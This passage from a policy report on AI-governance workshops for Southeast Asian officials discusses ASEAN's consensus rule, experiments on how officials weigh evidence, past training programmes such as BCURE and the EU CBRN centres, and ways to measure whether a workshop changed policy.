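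Documents with similar "chair's" titles can differ greatly in authority. The statement that the Philippines issued as chair of the ASEAN summit in May 2026 begins "We, the Member States" (ASEAN (2026)), and the governments reaffirm and underscore points in their own name. A workshop chair who summarises a discussion has no authority to speak for governments in this way. Officials who bring home a "chair's" document should check whether it is written in the name of the governments or only of the chair.

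### ASEAN's own rule

In Southeast Asia, a workshop text meant to become regional policy must also pass a stricter test, which is consensus among ASEAN's member governments. Article 20 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle for decisions but does not define consensus. In practice, a proposal goes ahead if no member objects strongly enough to stop it, and members usually test this in private before the formal meeting. ASEAN has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in 2025, so a 75% rule would let nine governments adopt a position on frontier AI over the objections of the other two, whereas one determined government can block it under ASEAN's rule.

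The Charter contains two possible ways around a deadlock, both limited. Under one of them, if members can't reach consensus, the summit of leaders may decide how to take a specific decision. But the leaders would normally need consensus to choose the method, so a government willing to block a text can probably block the choice of method too.

Chua and colleagues suggest ASEAN Minus X as a fallback, which would let willing members proceed without the others. Under Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter, the formula applies to economic commitments, and members may use it only "where there is a consensus to do so". A government that wanted no regional position could therefore block its use. Lawyers might present incident reporting as part of a digital trade agreement, but a commitment on loss of control would be hard to describe as economic. According to Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge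 of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus*, proposals to make decisions more flexible, possibly by extending the formula to other issues, have had no success so far. Willing governments can still cooperate outside ASEAN, but without its name and secretariat.

The consensus rule also makes a text hard to change once members have adopted it. ASEAN's approach to Myanmar rests on a Five-Point Consensus from 2021, the year of the military coup there. Theresa Lazaro, the Philippine foreign minister and this year's ASEAN chair, thinks it needs some kind of review, and several members have raised the idea. But she said any adjustment would require agreement among the member states (DVB, 2026). A regional text on AI could have the same problem sooner, because the systems it describes may be obsolete within a year or two. It would help if the original text set a review date and lapsed then unless members renewed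 it.

Changing the rule itself is even less likely, because any amendment to the Charter needs consensus among the leaders and then ratification by every member. In May 2026 the leaders agreed on the first amendment since 2007, according to Thai PBS World's *Timor-Leste to chair ASEAN in 2029*. It adds Timor-Leste to the list of members and changes the flag and emblem, and even this had to wait for domestic procedures in all 11 countries.

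Organisers frustrated by the consensus rule tend to overlook its advantages. Small states can't be outvoted, which is one reason they take part. The civil society members in the voting example lacked this protection in the first round. Any text adopted under the rule also has every government's support, which makes it harder to ignore.

For a workshop, finding a government that would object therefore matters more than winning every participant's approval. A text goes to ASEAN's working group on AI, then to a meeting of senior digital officials, then to the digital ministers, and an objection can stop it at each stage. The facilitator's interviews are a good time to look for such objections, because officials will often admit on the telephone what their ministers could never accept. Chua and two co-authors have proposed that ASEAN adopt a declaration on AI governance in 2027, when they expect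 Singapore to chair it. A workshop held before then could test two or three specific sentences on incident reporting with officials from all 11 governments and, if the participants allow it, give the working group a record of who objected and why.

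## Does giving officials evidence change what they believe and do?

Comparing officials who received evidence with similar officials who did not is a better test of a workshop's effect than asking participants at the end whether it was useful, since many will say yes out of politeness. Researchers have made this comparison in several experiments, mostly on subjects far from AI, such as tax reminders and school health. The results are fairly encouraging about whether officials will listen, but less so about whether they weigh evidence well. Only a few of the experiments measured what governments did afterwards.

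### Why compare at all?

Suppose ten governments send officials to a workshop on AI incidents in March, and by December four of them have an office that takes incident reports. Some of those four would probably have opened an office anyway, perhaps because their ministers had read about the Medicare breach. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the workshop (the counterfactual), so researchers estimate it from a comparison group that did not attend. If three out of ten similar governments that sent nobody also opened an office, the workshop may account for only one of the four.

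This comparison misleads if the groups differed from the start. Ministries that already care about AI are more likely to send someone and more likely to open an office, so the workshop would look effective even if it taught nothing. Random assignment addresses this by using a lottery to decide who gets a place, which spreads keen ministries roughly equally between the groups, along with differences nobody thought to measure. Chance can still produce lopsided groups, especially small ones, so researchers report a margin of uncertainty. With only ten governments, that margin would be too wide to settle much.

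A lottery can also decide which information each person receives. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a southern US state. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, picked at random. Every legislator was briefed, and the bills left out of each legislator's briefing served as the comparison.

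### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

The best evidence that a short session can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in late 2016, shortly before their terms began. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 were not invited but could attend the rest of the convention.

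At the session, a local instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several randomised trials. In Peru, a simple letter raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The mayors saw a template and took home a printed summary.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the comparison group, 32% already used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21 points, so the session may have had almost no effect or twice the estimated one. Mayors and tax staff gave similar answers when Hjort and colleagues analysed them separately, which makes it less likely that mayors were just trying to please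 the interviewer.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Younger mayors and those with degrees were more likely to attend, so comparing attendees with everyone else would have mixed the session's effect with existing differences between the mayors. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with the others and attributed the difference to those who attended. A ten-point effect among attendees therefore corresponds to roughly four points among everyone invited. This method assumes that the invitation changed nothing for mayors who stayed away. The researchers later emailed those mayors a link to the summary, but relatively few clicked on it.

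It is less clear why the session worked. More than a year later, officials from the attendees' municipalities gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect, with errors about 20% smaller than in the comparison group. This was true of tax staff as well as mayors, so somebody apparently passed the information on. But no group of mayors heard the recommendation without the research behind it. A trusted organisation might have achieved the same result by telling them to send letters without citing any studies.

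### How officials weigh a new study

Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on beliefs with 764 municipal officials. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, and most then saw the result of one real study. On average they moved their guess about a third of the way towards the study's figure, though about a quarter never changed it.

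How far they should have moved depends on how precise the study was. The standard rule, named after the statistician Thomas Bayes, is:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = old variance ÷ (old variance + study variance)

Variance here measures uncertainty and is the square of the standard deviation. In this invented example, an official expects staff training to cut successful email scams by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4. A study finds a cut of 20 points. If its standard deviation is also 4, then *k* is 16 ÷ 32, or 0.5, and her new estimate should be 15. If the study is smaller and its standard deviation is 8, *k* falls to 16 ÷ 80, or 0.2, and her new estimate should be 12. An official who ignores precision would reach the same estimate in both cases.

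Many officials nearly ignore the evidence they are given. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed people during breaks at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Of 526 eligible attendees, 162 took part, including government staff, development bank staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw new results, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the size and precision of the results and compared people who saw different ones.

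Participants paid too little attention to confidence intervals and changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. Together, these two errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the Bayesian rule implies. Participants were also overconfident. The range they thought likely to contain the true effect was 31% narrower than it should have been. Government officials started with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, though they knew the programmes less well. But the researchers' errors were not significantly smaller, so workshop organisers can't assume that expert speakers avoid them.

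The Brazilian results support only part of this. Officials there also reacted too weakly to a study's size. One study had almost 11 times as many participants as another, so by the Bayesian rule officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their own guess. They gave it less than twice as much. Hjort and colleagues found no general preference for good news, but their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise. The evidence that officials neglect precision is therefore stronger than the evidence that they resist bad news, which they may do only in some groups or when the question is put in certain ways.

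### Can training make officials better judges?

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tried to teach the skill directly. Their participants were about 200 people entering Pakistan's senior civil service, whom they call deputy ministers, although these officials are chosen by exam, not elected. A lottery gave some a textbook on telling cause from coincidence and others a self-help book. Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words on their book, and months later watched and discussed a lecture by one of its authors. Giving the comparison group a book too was sensible, because otherwise the extra attention and the prizes for good essays might have explained the results.

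Officials who studied the textbook later scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in the training academy's research methods exam and 0.5 higher in its public policy exam. They were also more willing to spend public money on randomised trials and less willing to spend it on studies that only showed a correlation.

In one test, officials chose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building school computer labs. They first estimated how deworming would affect earnings 20 years later, then read that a trial had found a 13% increase in hourly earnings. Among the trained officials, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while the comparison group barely reacted to the trial. The researchers had told everyone that they favoured the computer labs, so the trained officials were not just adopting the researchers' preference.

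The rise came only from officials who had expected less than 13%. Trained officials who had expected more than 13% lowered their estimates but mostly kept their original choice. Keeping it could be reasonable, because a 13% increase could still make deworming the better option.

Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) later reported, in conference slides of the same title, that the training had also affected real budgets. A year afterwards, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy backed by trial evidence, and they recommended three times as much money. This would be a remarkable effect for a course, but Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered the trial in December 2022, more than a year after the training had ended. Researchers normally register a trial in advance, so that they can't choose the most flattering outcome once they have the data. This registration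 came too late to show that the budget analysis was planned from the start, though it may well have been.

The training was also far more demanding than a regional workshop. It took several months, was compulsory and counted towards the officials' final grade. Its main lesson, the value of randomised trials, suits frontier AI badly because nobody can run one on a catastrophe. Officials have to rely on incident reports, laboratory tests and expert judgement instead. An official who has learned to trust only trials might conclude that there is no evidence of risk. A course for a frontier AI workshop would need to teach officials how to judge these weaker kinds of evidence, and this experiment did not test such teaching.

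### Stories, facts and AI

One of the larger experiments concerned AI policy, although it measured only attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, others contained expert information, and those sent to the comparison group described only the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

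Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison group, and stories raised it by 34%. Legislators were equally interested whether an email presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue. But engagement meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar, according to a summary by Schiff and Schiff on The Living Library. The percentages are also relative, so if five in every hundred offices in the comparison group had clicked, a 34% increase would bring that to fewer than seven.

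Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Organisers can reasonably use a story to attract officials to a session, but high attendance doesn't show that the story has persuaded them.

### Workshops about AI itself

The experiment closest to a real AI workshop also comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned elite civil servants to educational workshops on AI. Officials who attended became more willing to adopt AI and favoured digitisation more in their funding decisions. A second lottery exposed some officials to activism about fairness in AI, which had the opposite effect on both. On an online platform, members of the public rated the efforts of officials who had attended the workshops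 higher and those of officials exposed to the activism lower.

The fairness material was about a present harm, and the experiment did not measure whether officials became better at handling incidents or questioning developers. But it suggests that a workshop's content can make officials more or less willing to adopt AI. Teaching only what AI can do for a ministry will probably make officials more enthusiastic about buying it, while teaching only the dangers may put them off useful systems, such as software that detects cancer.

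The same researchers had earlier planned a more direct test of this. In *Training Policymakers in AI*, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021) proposed dividing 300 officials into three groups and teaching one the benefits of AI, another its dangers and the third nothing. The 2024 paper may have grown out of this plan, but it describes a different design.

Three newer trials deal with related questions, though none is about frontier risk. Rojas and Scartascini (2025), in *Debiasing policymakers*, tested whether training in behavioural economics, the study of predictable errors in people's decisions, makes officials less prone to such errors. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, addresses the same question with a randomised trial in an online course. Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2026), in *AI at the World Bank*, registered a completed experiment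 on how policymakers use evidence about AI and productivity.

### From reminder letters to frontier AI

The Brazilian result is weak evidence about whether a rule on AI incidents would be adopted, because Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial. A mayor who likes the idea of reminder letters can order them the following week, but the AI rule would have to get past a director, other ministries and the cabinet.

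The mayors also learned about a remedy that had already worked elsewhere. A presenter on frontier AI can describe breaches and show how models fail, but cannot cite several trials in which a reporting rule reduced the damage. Officials therefore have to accept a proposal based on reasoning, and we can't infer how they would respond to such a proposal from experiments on how people respond to measured effects.

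Results also take longer to appear than in tax collection, where an office can see within a year whether more people have paid. A government that adopts an incident-reporting rule may wait years for a serious breach, and a year with no reports could mean that the rule works, that nothing happened, or that incidents went unreported. Officials will therefore have little feedback to help them defend the rule's budget.

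A session on an AI incident law would therefore probably change policy less often than the session in Brazil. Some smaller steps are more like reminder letters. For example, an official running a cybersecurity agency could publish an address for AI incident reports and assign someone to read them without waiting for a new law. If 20 governments attended a workshop on that step and it had the same effect as the Brazilian session, about two more of them would publish an address than would have otherwise, though anything from none to four is plausible. That may be worth the cost of the workshop, but it is far less than a survey of satisfied participants would suggest.

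### What should an organiser change?

The Brazilian experiment is a good reason to give every participant one task that they have the authority to carry out, and a template for it. For the incident address, the template could be a one-page notice with blanks for the agency, the contact and the hours. The organiser should also supply a short summary for colleagues at home, since the knowledge in Brazil reached tax staff who had not attended the session. Hjort and colleagues did not test the template or the summary separately, but both take little work to produce.

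Presenters should show uncertainty in ways that officials are more likely to notice. Vivalt and Coville found that people paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw the number of participants instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Adding the range that contained the middle half of the results also made people more responsive to new evidence. In the earlier example of beginners attempting a laboratory task with or without an AI model, an official who reads "Nine of 20 succeeded with the model and six of 20 without it" can see how few people the result depends on. If she reads only "The model raised success by 50%", she can't see this and may take the result to her minister as a fact.

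The workshop programme should include a fixed slot for unwelcome results. A presenter who recommends a safeguard should report the tests it failed alongside those it passed, in the same units. Officials can write down their estimate before they see a result, then explain to the person next to them why they did or didn't change it. The experiments used such estimates to measure beliefs but did not test whether writing them down makes people weigh bad news more fairly. Vivalt and Coville cite other experiments in which group deliberation, simple decision aids and combining several studies had some success in improving how people used evidence.

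The choice of presenter also matters. Vivalt, Coville and KC asked people at development bank workshops to choose between hypothetical education programmes (*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*). The participants, 156 policy professionals according to World Bank slides, would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.0 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. Nakajima (2021) similarly found that US education officials preferred studies from places like their own. The Brazilian officials gave no extra weight to studies from developing countries, but none of the studies they could see was from Brazil.

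A specialist from the region should therefore present the main evidence where possible. Officials are more likely to accept evidence from such a specialist, whether or not it is right, so the organiser should have someone from outside the region check the slides first.

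## What did similar programmes in other fields achieve?

Governments and development banks were training officials from poorer countries long before frontier AI existed, and evaluators have followed up with some of those officials after they returned to work. The World Bank and the British government ran programmes with methods similar to those of AI workshops. An EU programme with regional centres for chemical, biological and nuclear risk was closer in subject. Participants usually learned what the trainers taught, but whether they used it seems to have depended largely on their workplace. Evaluators could seldom show what governments gained.

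### From the classroom to the desk

The largest of these studies is the World Bank's *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008). The Bank was spending about $720 million a year on training people in client countries. More than 90% of this funded training within larger projects, such as courses for nurses in a health project. The rest funded about 700 courses a year at the World Bank Institute, the Bank's teaching arm. The Institute's courses resembled an AI workshop more closely, as their median length was three days and government staff were the largest group of participants.

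The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the board and not to management, surveyed participants in six countries and examined 37 training programmes in four. Participants in most programmes learned something, though sometimes not much. The Institute tested participants before and after 45 of its courses. The average score rose from 43% to 53%, but about a fifth of the courses showed no statistically significant gain.

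More participants gained knowledge than changed how they worked. Half of the Institute's participants, and 60% of those in project training, said the training had substantially improved key parts of their work. Most of the others reported smaller changes, but fewer than one in six of them could give an example. Among those who reported less than a substantial effect, only 8% said they had gained no new knowledge, while many more said the course had little to do with their main work.

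The survey relied on people's accounts of their own work and had no comparison group of untrained colleagues. Only 23% of the people contacted replied, and only 11% in Mexico. The Bank's managers objected that this was too little evidence for such broad conclusions. They also thought it unrealistic to expect every course to change behaviour measurably, since a course on an emerging global issue might prove useful years later.

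AI workshop organisers could make the same defence. It is reasonable, but it would excuse a course that never achieves anything, unless the organiser states beforehand what should happen and by when. The figure of one half is not a forecast for AI workshops. The evaluators left out events held mainly for networking, as well as most of the Institute's regional programmes. They also had no international benchmark, and some members of the board committee that discussed the study thought half was a good result.

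### 1,780 officials in Pakistan, 45 in Kenya

Britain's Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) programme was closer in purpose to AI workshops, because it tried to change how officials make policy. It cost £15.7 million and ran from 2013 to 2017, with six projects in 12 African and Asian countries. The *Final Evaluation of the Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) Programme* (Vogel and Punton, 2018) drew on consultations with 567 people over three years. It focused on six of the countries and compared the training in four of them.

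| Country | People trained | Cost per person | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1,780 | £594 | More knowledge, but most trainees unlikely to have a chance to use it |
| Bangladesh | 400 | £1,488 | More knowledge, too early to judge most trainees' behaviour |
| Zimbabwe | 49 | £1,963 | Changed work in one ministry, much less effect in parliament |
| Kenya | 45 | £4,555 | Changed work, with less evidence of this in the health ministry than in parliament |

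The costs here are total spending divided by the number of trainees. Vogel and Punton give lower costs per person for Bangladesh (£1,148) and Kenya (£3,950), but those figures don't match their own totals.

The course in Pakistan trained the most officials, but it was part of compulsory training for all civil servants, including many whose jobs gave them no reason to assess research. In Kenya, BCURE chose people who already handled evidence at work and coached them after the course.

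The Kenyan approach was not necessarily better value. If half of the Kenyan trainees changed how they worked, each change cost about £9,100. The Pakistani programme would match that cost if one trainee in 15 did the same. The evaluators don't report what share of trainees changed how they worked in either country, and the countries also differed in politics and institutions.

The evaluators found little sign that trained officials influenced their colleagues and managers, although the planners had hoped they would. In Brazil, the advice on tax reminder letters apparently did spread, perhaps because a mayor who wants to send them has to involve the tax office, whereas an official can read research more critically without involving anyone else.

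BCURE's largest achievements were new rules and procedures. In Sierra Leone, ministries had to consider evidence when they submitted a policy to the cabinet, and a new unit checked what happened afterwards. Bangladesh's cabinet adopted guidelines on using evidence. The evaluators saw significant progress in both countries and in Kenya's parliament, but they called these findings tentative and warned that the new procedures in Bangladesh and Sierra Leone might not be followed in practice. The funder, DFID, which was the British development ministry of the time, was less cautious. In its *Management Response Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence*, it welcomed "good results across the twelve partner countries", although the evaluation had concentrated on six.

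### What helped people use their training

One World Bank export project in Bangladesh trained staff at two agencies. Evaluators rated the results good at the National Board of Revenue and poor at the Tariff Commission. Staff at the Board learned and practised using customs software as the agency computerised its transactions, and UN consultants stayed for two years to help. Staff at the Commission took a more theoretical course on analysing trade policy. The Commission's leaders changed often and had little commitment to reform, and its staff could not be sure how long they would stay.

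The two agencies shared a country, a project and a funder, so none of these explains the difference. However, the evaluators acknowledged that software is easier to teach than trade policy, and a workshop on frontier AI is probably more like the trade policy course. The first agency also had several advantages, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

The other cases suggest four conditions for success, starting with the choice of participants. One trainee on a World Bank Institute programme in Bangladesh estimated that 30% of participants needed the course for their work, 30% came to represent their organisations and 40% came to fill seats. This was only one person's guess, but at that rate only six people in a 20-seat workshop would need the course. Daily allowances can make selection worse, because managers may give out places as rewards.

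A competitive application process helps to keep the wrong people from attending. A procurement project in Bangladesh screened applicants for its training of trainers, then invited the best performers back for later courses. A ministry with only one person working on AI can't hold a competition, but the organiser could still ask how that person would use the training. Written criteria are not enough. BCURE had strict ones in Bangladesh, but some of the wrong people still came, possibly because managers had their own reasons for sending them.

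Participants also need a task to return to and the means to do it. Burkina Faso trained human resources managers to evaluate staff performance long before the government had decided to introduce such evaluations. Teaching officials to run an AI incident desk that their government has no plans to open would be a similar mistake. In the World Bank survey, more than a third of participants who tried to apply their training lacked the material resources to do so.

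Support from managers and colleagues was the strongest predictor of how much participants in that survey thought the training had affected their work. This result needs some caution because the same people rated both, and someone who is happy at work may give high ratings to everything. But Vogel and Punton found something similar in Kenya, where senior staff asked for evidence and recognised good work, which encouraged trainees to produce more of it. In Pakistan, where trainees had no such encouragement, the course appeared to have much less effect.

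Vogel and Punton suggest giving senior officials their own half-day or one-day session, because they need different information and are hard to recruit for longer. An organiser who invites one senior and one junior official from each government could therefore teach the two groups separately, then bring each pair together at the end to agree on what the junior official will do at home.

The last condition is help after the course. In Kenya, BCURE staff helped trainees write policy briefs, and in Bangladesh they helped ministries draft real policies. Governments were more likely to adopt work that staff did alongside officials than work staff did for them. This kind of help requires a flexible funder. DFID tied payments to targets set in advance, which made it hard for projects to adjust when priorities changed or an official moved on.

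Follow-up is easy to neglect because it falls outside the event's budget. Evaluators were able to rate follow-up for six World Bank Institute programmes and found it adequate in only two. The Institute did not pay for it in either case.

These four conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly evaluators' judgement. Nobody randomly assigned some officials to receive follow-up and others to go without. Two separate teams of evaluators arrived at much the same list, but both started from the existing research on adult learning, so their agreement is not fully independent.

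The World Bank's evaluators partly assumed that training needs resources to work. If trainees had no computers at work, for example, the evaluators could infer that computer training had failed. This inference is sensible, but it isn't separate evidence that resources matter. Vogel and Punton thought a comparison group was impossible for a programme spread across whole governments. They knew that officials might tell them what they wanted to hear, so they aimed to draw at least 40% of their interviewees from outside the programme.

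### Biological and nuclear risk: the EU's regional centres

None of the training programmes tested whether neighbouring governments would work together on a security risk. The EU has encouraged such cooperation since 2010 through its Centres of Excellence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Each government names a contact person and forms a team from several ministries. The team answers a questionnaire about the country's weaknesses and then writes a national action plan. Eight regional offices bring the countries together and help them propose joint projects. The budget for 2014 to 2020 was €130 million.

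The European Court of Auditors (2014) concluded that the EU's Centres of Excellence could help to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its later report, *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018), found that by October 2017, more than seven years after the launch, the network had 58 partner countries. Most had a contact person and a national team, but only 26 had completed the questionnaire and 18 had an action plan.

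One reason was that participation was voluntary, and some governments were unstable or lacked the will. Another was that the EU's research centre had too few staff to help everyone. Countries waited an average of 19 months for a workshop on their questionnaire or plan. An AI workshop organiser who offers follow-up to ten governments should first work out how many its staff can help at once.

Cooperation between countries developed more slowly than the national teams did. Among the projects with enough information to judge, about 70% of activities were national and 30% regional, because governments wanted to meet their own needs first. Experts from all the South East Asian partner countries did not meet to discuss regional priorities until April 2016, and the seven project proposals they produced needed significant revision. Progress was slow even though the region already had ASEAN and a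 shared interest in preventing epidemics, so one meeting on AI there is unlikely to produce a joint programme.

Participants particularly liked the tabletop and field exercises and asked for more of them. Their enthusiasm is a good reason to include an exercise in an AI workshop, but it doesn't show that they would respond better to a real emergency. Only "a handful" of training activities continued after their project funding ended. Some projects repeated introductory courses without reusing earlier materials, partly because the shared website was incomplete and hard to search.

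Some policy results were visible. Zambia passed a law in 2015 that led to a national counter-terrorism centre, whose responsibilities include CBRN risks. The network gave it a prize for the biggest national success, but a prize from the organisers is weak evidence that they caused the success. Georgia adopted an action plan with 118 measures, and a major donor from outside the EU promised to align its future help with the plan. But Georgia had not used the network's method to write the plan, so it is unclear how much credit the network deserves.

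The auditors' main conclusion is that the centres have helped to reduce CBRN threats, but they also found the objectives and indicators too poor to assess whether countries had become better prepared. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the first means only that national teams and plans probably help. The auditors visited three countries and received survey replies from 11 of the 18 national contacts they approached, so they saw only part of the network.

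The choice of projects raises the same question about priorities as AI workshops do. The EU accepted proposals first come, first served, without ranking them by risk. Only five of 66 projects dealt exclusively with chemical risks, which the EU's intelligence centre considered the most likely to occur. In 2014 the auditors had recommended concentrating money where the danger to the EU was greatest, but the network grew from 43 countries to 58. This expansion weakened it as a tool of EU security, although the 15 new members may well have disagreed.

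### Lasting attitudes and safer networks

Workshops may also affect how participants see each other. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) compared young Sri Lankans from different ethnic groups who had attended a four-day peace workshop with similar young people who had not. A year after the workshop, the participants showed more empathy for people of the other ethnicity and gave more money to help poor children from that group. One of the comparison groups had been nominated for the workshop but missed out because of budget cuts, which makes the comparison fairer than one with people nobody had nominated, although attendance was not randomly assigned.

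This evidence concerns attitudes and doesn't show any effect on policy. It gives some reason to hope that officials who meet at a workshop will still trust each other a year later. However, the participants were teenagers in a civil war, and officials from neighbouring ministries may start with more goodwill and have less room to improve.

In *Cybersecurity Capacity: Does It Matter?* (2019), Dutton, Creese and colleagues, several of them from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, compared countries and found that internet users tended to fare better where national cybersecurity capacity was more developed. This supports the aim of building capacity but provides little evidence on whether workshops are a good way to build it, because the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of other measures, such as hiring engineers or passing laws.

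### How AI differs

AI changes faster than the subjects of these programmes. EU projects on CBRN risk took more than 18 months on average to get from proposal to launch. An AI project that took as long would start with examples from models that few people still used. Organisers can reduce this problem by focusing follow-up on things that change slowly, such as who receives an incident report and who has the authority to disconnect a system.

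AI also has fewer agreed standards. A CBRN team can compare its country's laws with international treaties, and a customs officer can see whether the software has accepted a form. An official who returns from an AI workshop has nothing similar to check against, so her director has less to ask for or enforce. A procedure like Sierra Leone's might still work. Even without an agreed technical standard, a cabinet could require any ministry proposing to buy an AI system to submit evidence of how it was tested.

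Private control of AI is harder to address through training. The EU's CBRN experts recommend that a country first identify and secure its dangerous materials, which are on its own territory. A ministry can't do this with a model that a foreign company runs on servers abroad. It may depend on that company even to learn of an incident, as in the Medicare breach.

Cybersecurity is the closest match in this respect, because private companies also own much of the software that governments depend on. Cybersecurity agencies already take reports of software flaws from foreign companies and warn the organisations at risk. An AI workshop could start with those channels and ask each agency what it would need to change to handle an incident caused by an AI agent.

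## How can organisers tell whether a workshop changed policy?

The EU's auditors could not tell whether its regional centres had made countries better prepared, because the programme's objectives and indicators were poor. Organisers of AI workshops can avoid this problem by deciding before the first session what should change and how they would detect it. A single workshop will still rarely produce proof that it changed policy, but it can produce enough evidence to judge whether a claim of influence is credible.

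### Four levels of measurement

Trainers often sort their measures by a four-level scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in management training, published in 1959. The levels are reaction (what participants thought of the training), learning (what they know or can do afterwards), behaviour (what they do differently at work) and results (what their organisations gain).

Suppose a workshop asks each government to publish an address for AI incident reports and to put someone in charge of it. At each level, organisers can learn more from a harder measure than from the easy one, which reveals little.

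| Level | Weak measure | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | "How satisfied were you?" | "Which session should we drop, and why?" |
| Learning | "How much did you learn?" | A written answer, three months later, on how to handle an invented breach |
| Behaviour | The number of participants who say they will act | A dated notice or briefing that a participant wrote |
| Results | A national AI strategy that came out after the workshop | The time a test report takes to reach someone who can act on it |

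A new strategy is weak evidence that a workshop changed policy, because the ministry may already have been writing it for two years. Organisers may still be tempted to cite it because it looks impressive in a letter to a funder. Even a published contact address achieves nothing if nobody reads the messages, so organisers could agree with each ministry that a test message will arrive at some point during the quarter, then time the reply.

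Measuring the higher levels takes longer and costs more, so most organisers stop early. *Retrospective Pretest* (Allen and Nimon, 2007) cites a finding that over 90% of professional development programmes measure reactions, and says trainers often consider learning too difficult to measure. Yet according to a research review by Grossman (2011), training has substantially smaller effects on behaviour at work than on tests of learning.

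### A score of 4.5 in Singapore

The National University of Singapore's *AI, Ethics and Governance for Leaders* (2025) evaluates a course held in Singapore from 28 to 30 October 2025. Twenty participants, some of them apparently from Malaysia, gave average ratings out of five of 4.48 for the course, 4.53 for its sessions and 4.68 for its speakers.

These marks are good, and the comments are friendly. One participant praised a speaker's sense of humour, another thought the course applied to Malaysia, and a third found the schedule very tight. But NUS reports no test of what participants knew, no follow-up at their workplaces and no comparison with people who did not attend. The three learning objectives were to understand principles of governance from Singapore's experience, to understand cybersecurity issues and the impact of AI, and to strengthen leadership. None of them specifies what participants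 would do on their return, so a later evaluator would not know what to look for.

It is also hard to tell whether 4.5 is unusually high. Allen and Nimon collected ratings of 75 one-hour sessions at a conference for American secondary school teachers, and the average was 4.29. The scales differ slightly, because a four meant "very good" on the teachers' scale and only "good" in Singapore. Still, an average above four seems fairly normal for a competent event.

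High marks from participants partly reflect how well the speakers perform. Sitzmann's *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions*, which combines many earlier studies, found that the instructor's style best predicted participants' reactions (a correlation of 0.66), followed by human interaction (0.56). QIC-WD's *Umbrella Summary Trainee Reactions* (2022) reports that the same research found only a modest relationship between reactions and what people knew immediately after training, and none with what they knew later. Sitzmann also found that questions about whether a session was useful were no more closely related to learning than questions about whether it was enjoyable.

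Satisfaction surveys are still worth the five minutes they take. Participants who liked their training were much more motivated and somewhat more confident afterwards, which may help an official who has to persuade her director. Organisers can also learn about practical problems, such as a schedule that was too tight. But the Singapore scores don't measure whether any of the 20 participants changed a procedure after they went home.

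### Why people misjudge what they learned

Many organisers ask participants to rate their knowledge before and after a workshop, but this can make a good workshop look harmful. The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues evaluated an Air Force communication skills course that aimed to make people less dogmatic, and participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it. In interviews, they said the course had shown them how dogmatic they had been all along.

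Participants in an AI workshop could easily rate their own knowledge lower at the end than at the start, even if they have learned a lot. An official who has used a chatbot for a year might rate her knowledge of AI risk at four out of five on the first morning. Two days later, after watching an AI agent leak a staff list, she might give herself a three because she now has a better idea of what there is to know. A comparison group doesn't solve this, as Howard (1980) points out in *Response-Shift Bias*, because only the workshop participants have changed their standard.

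One remedy is to ask participants at the end how much they know now and how much they knew before they came, so that they judge both by the same standard. But people expect training to work, want to look as if they have improved, and don't like to think they wasted two days, so they may remember knowing less than they did. When Allen and Nimon used this method at the teachers' conference, all 75 sessions showed a statistically significant gain. The average gain was 1.27 standard deviations, which is very large for an hour's talk. Some of the learning was surely real, but the method is a poor way to find out which sessions worked if all of them show a gain.

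The layout of the form affects the answers too. *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) compared four survey designs, assigning participants to them in turn from class lists. Estimates were most biased when a single form put "now" and "before" side by side, and least biased when the two were on separate forms. An organiser who relies on self-ratings should therefore collect the "now" form before handing out the one about the past.

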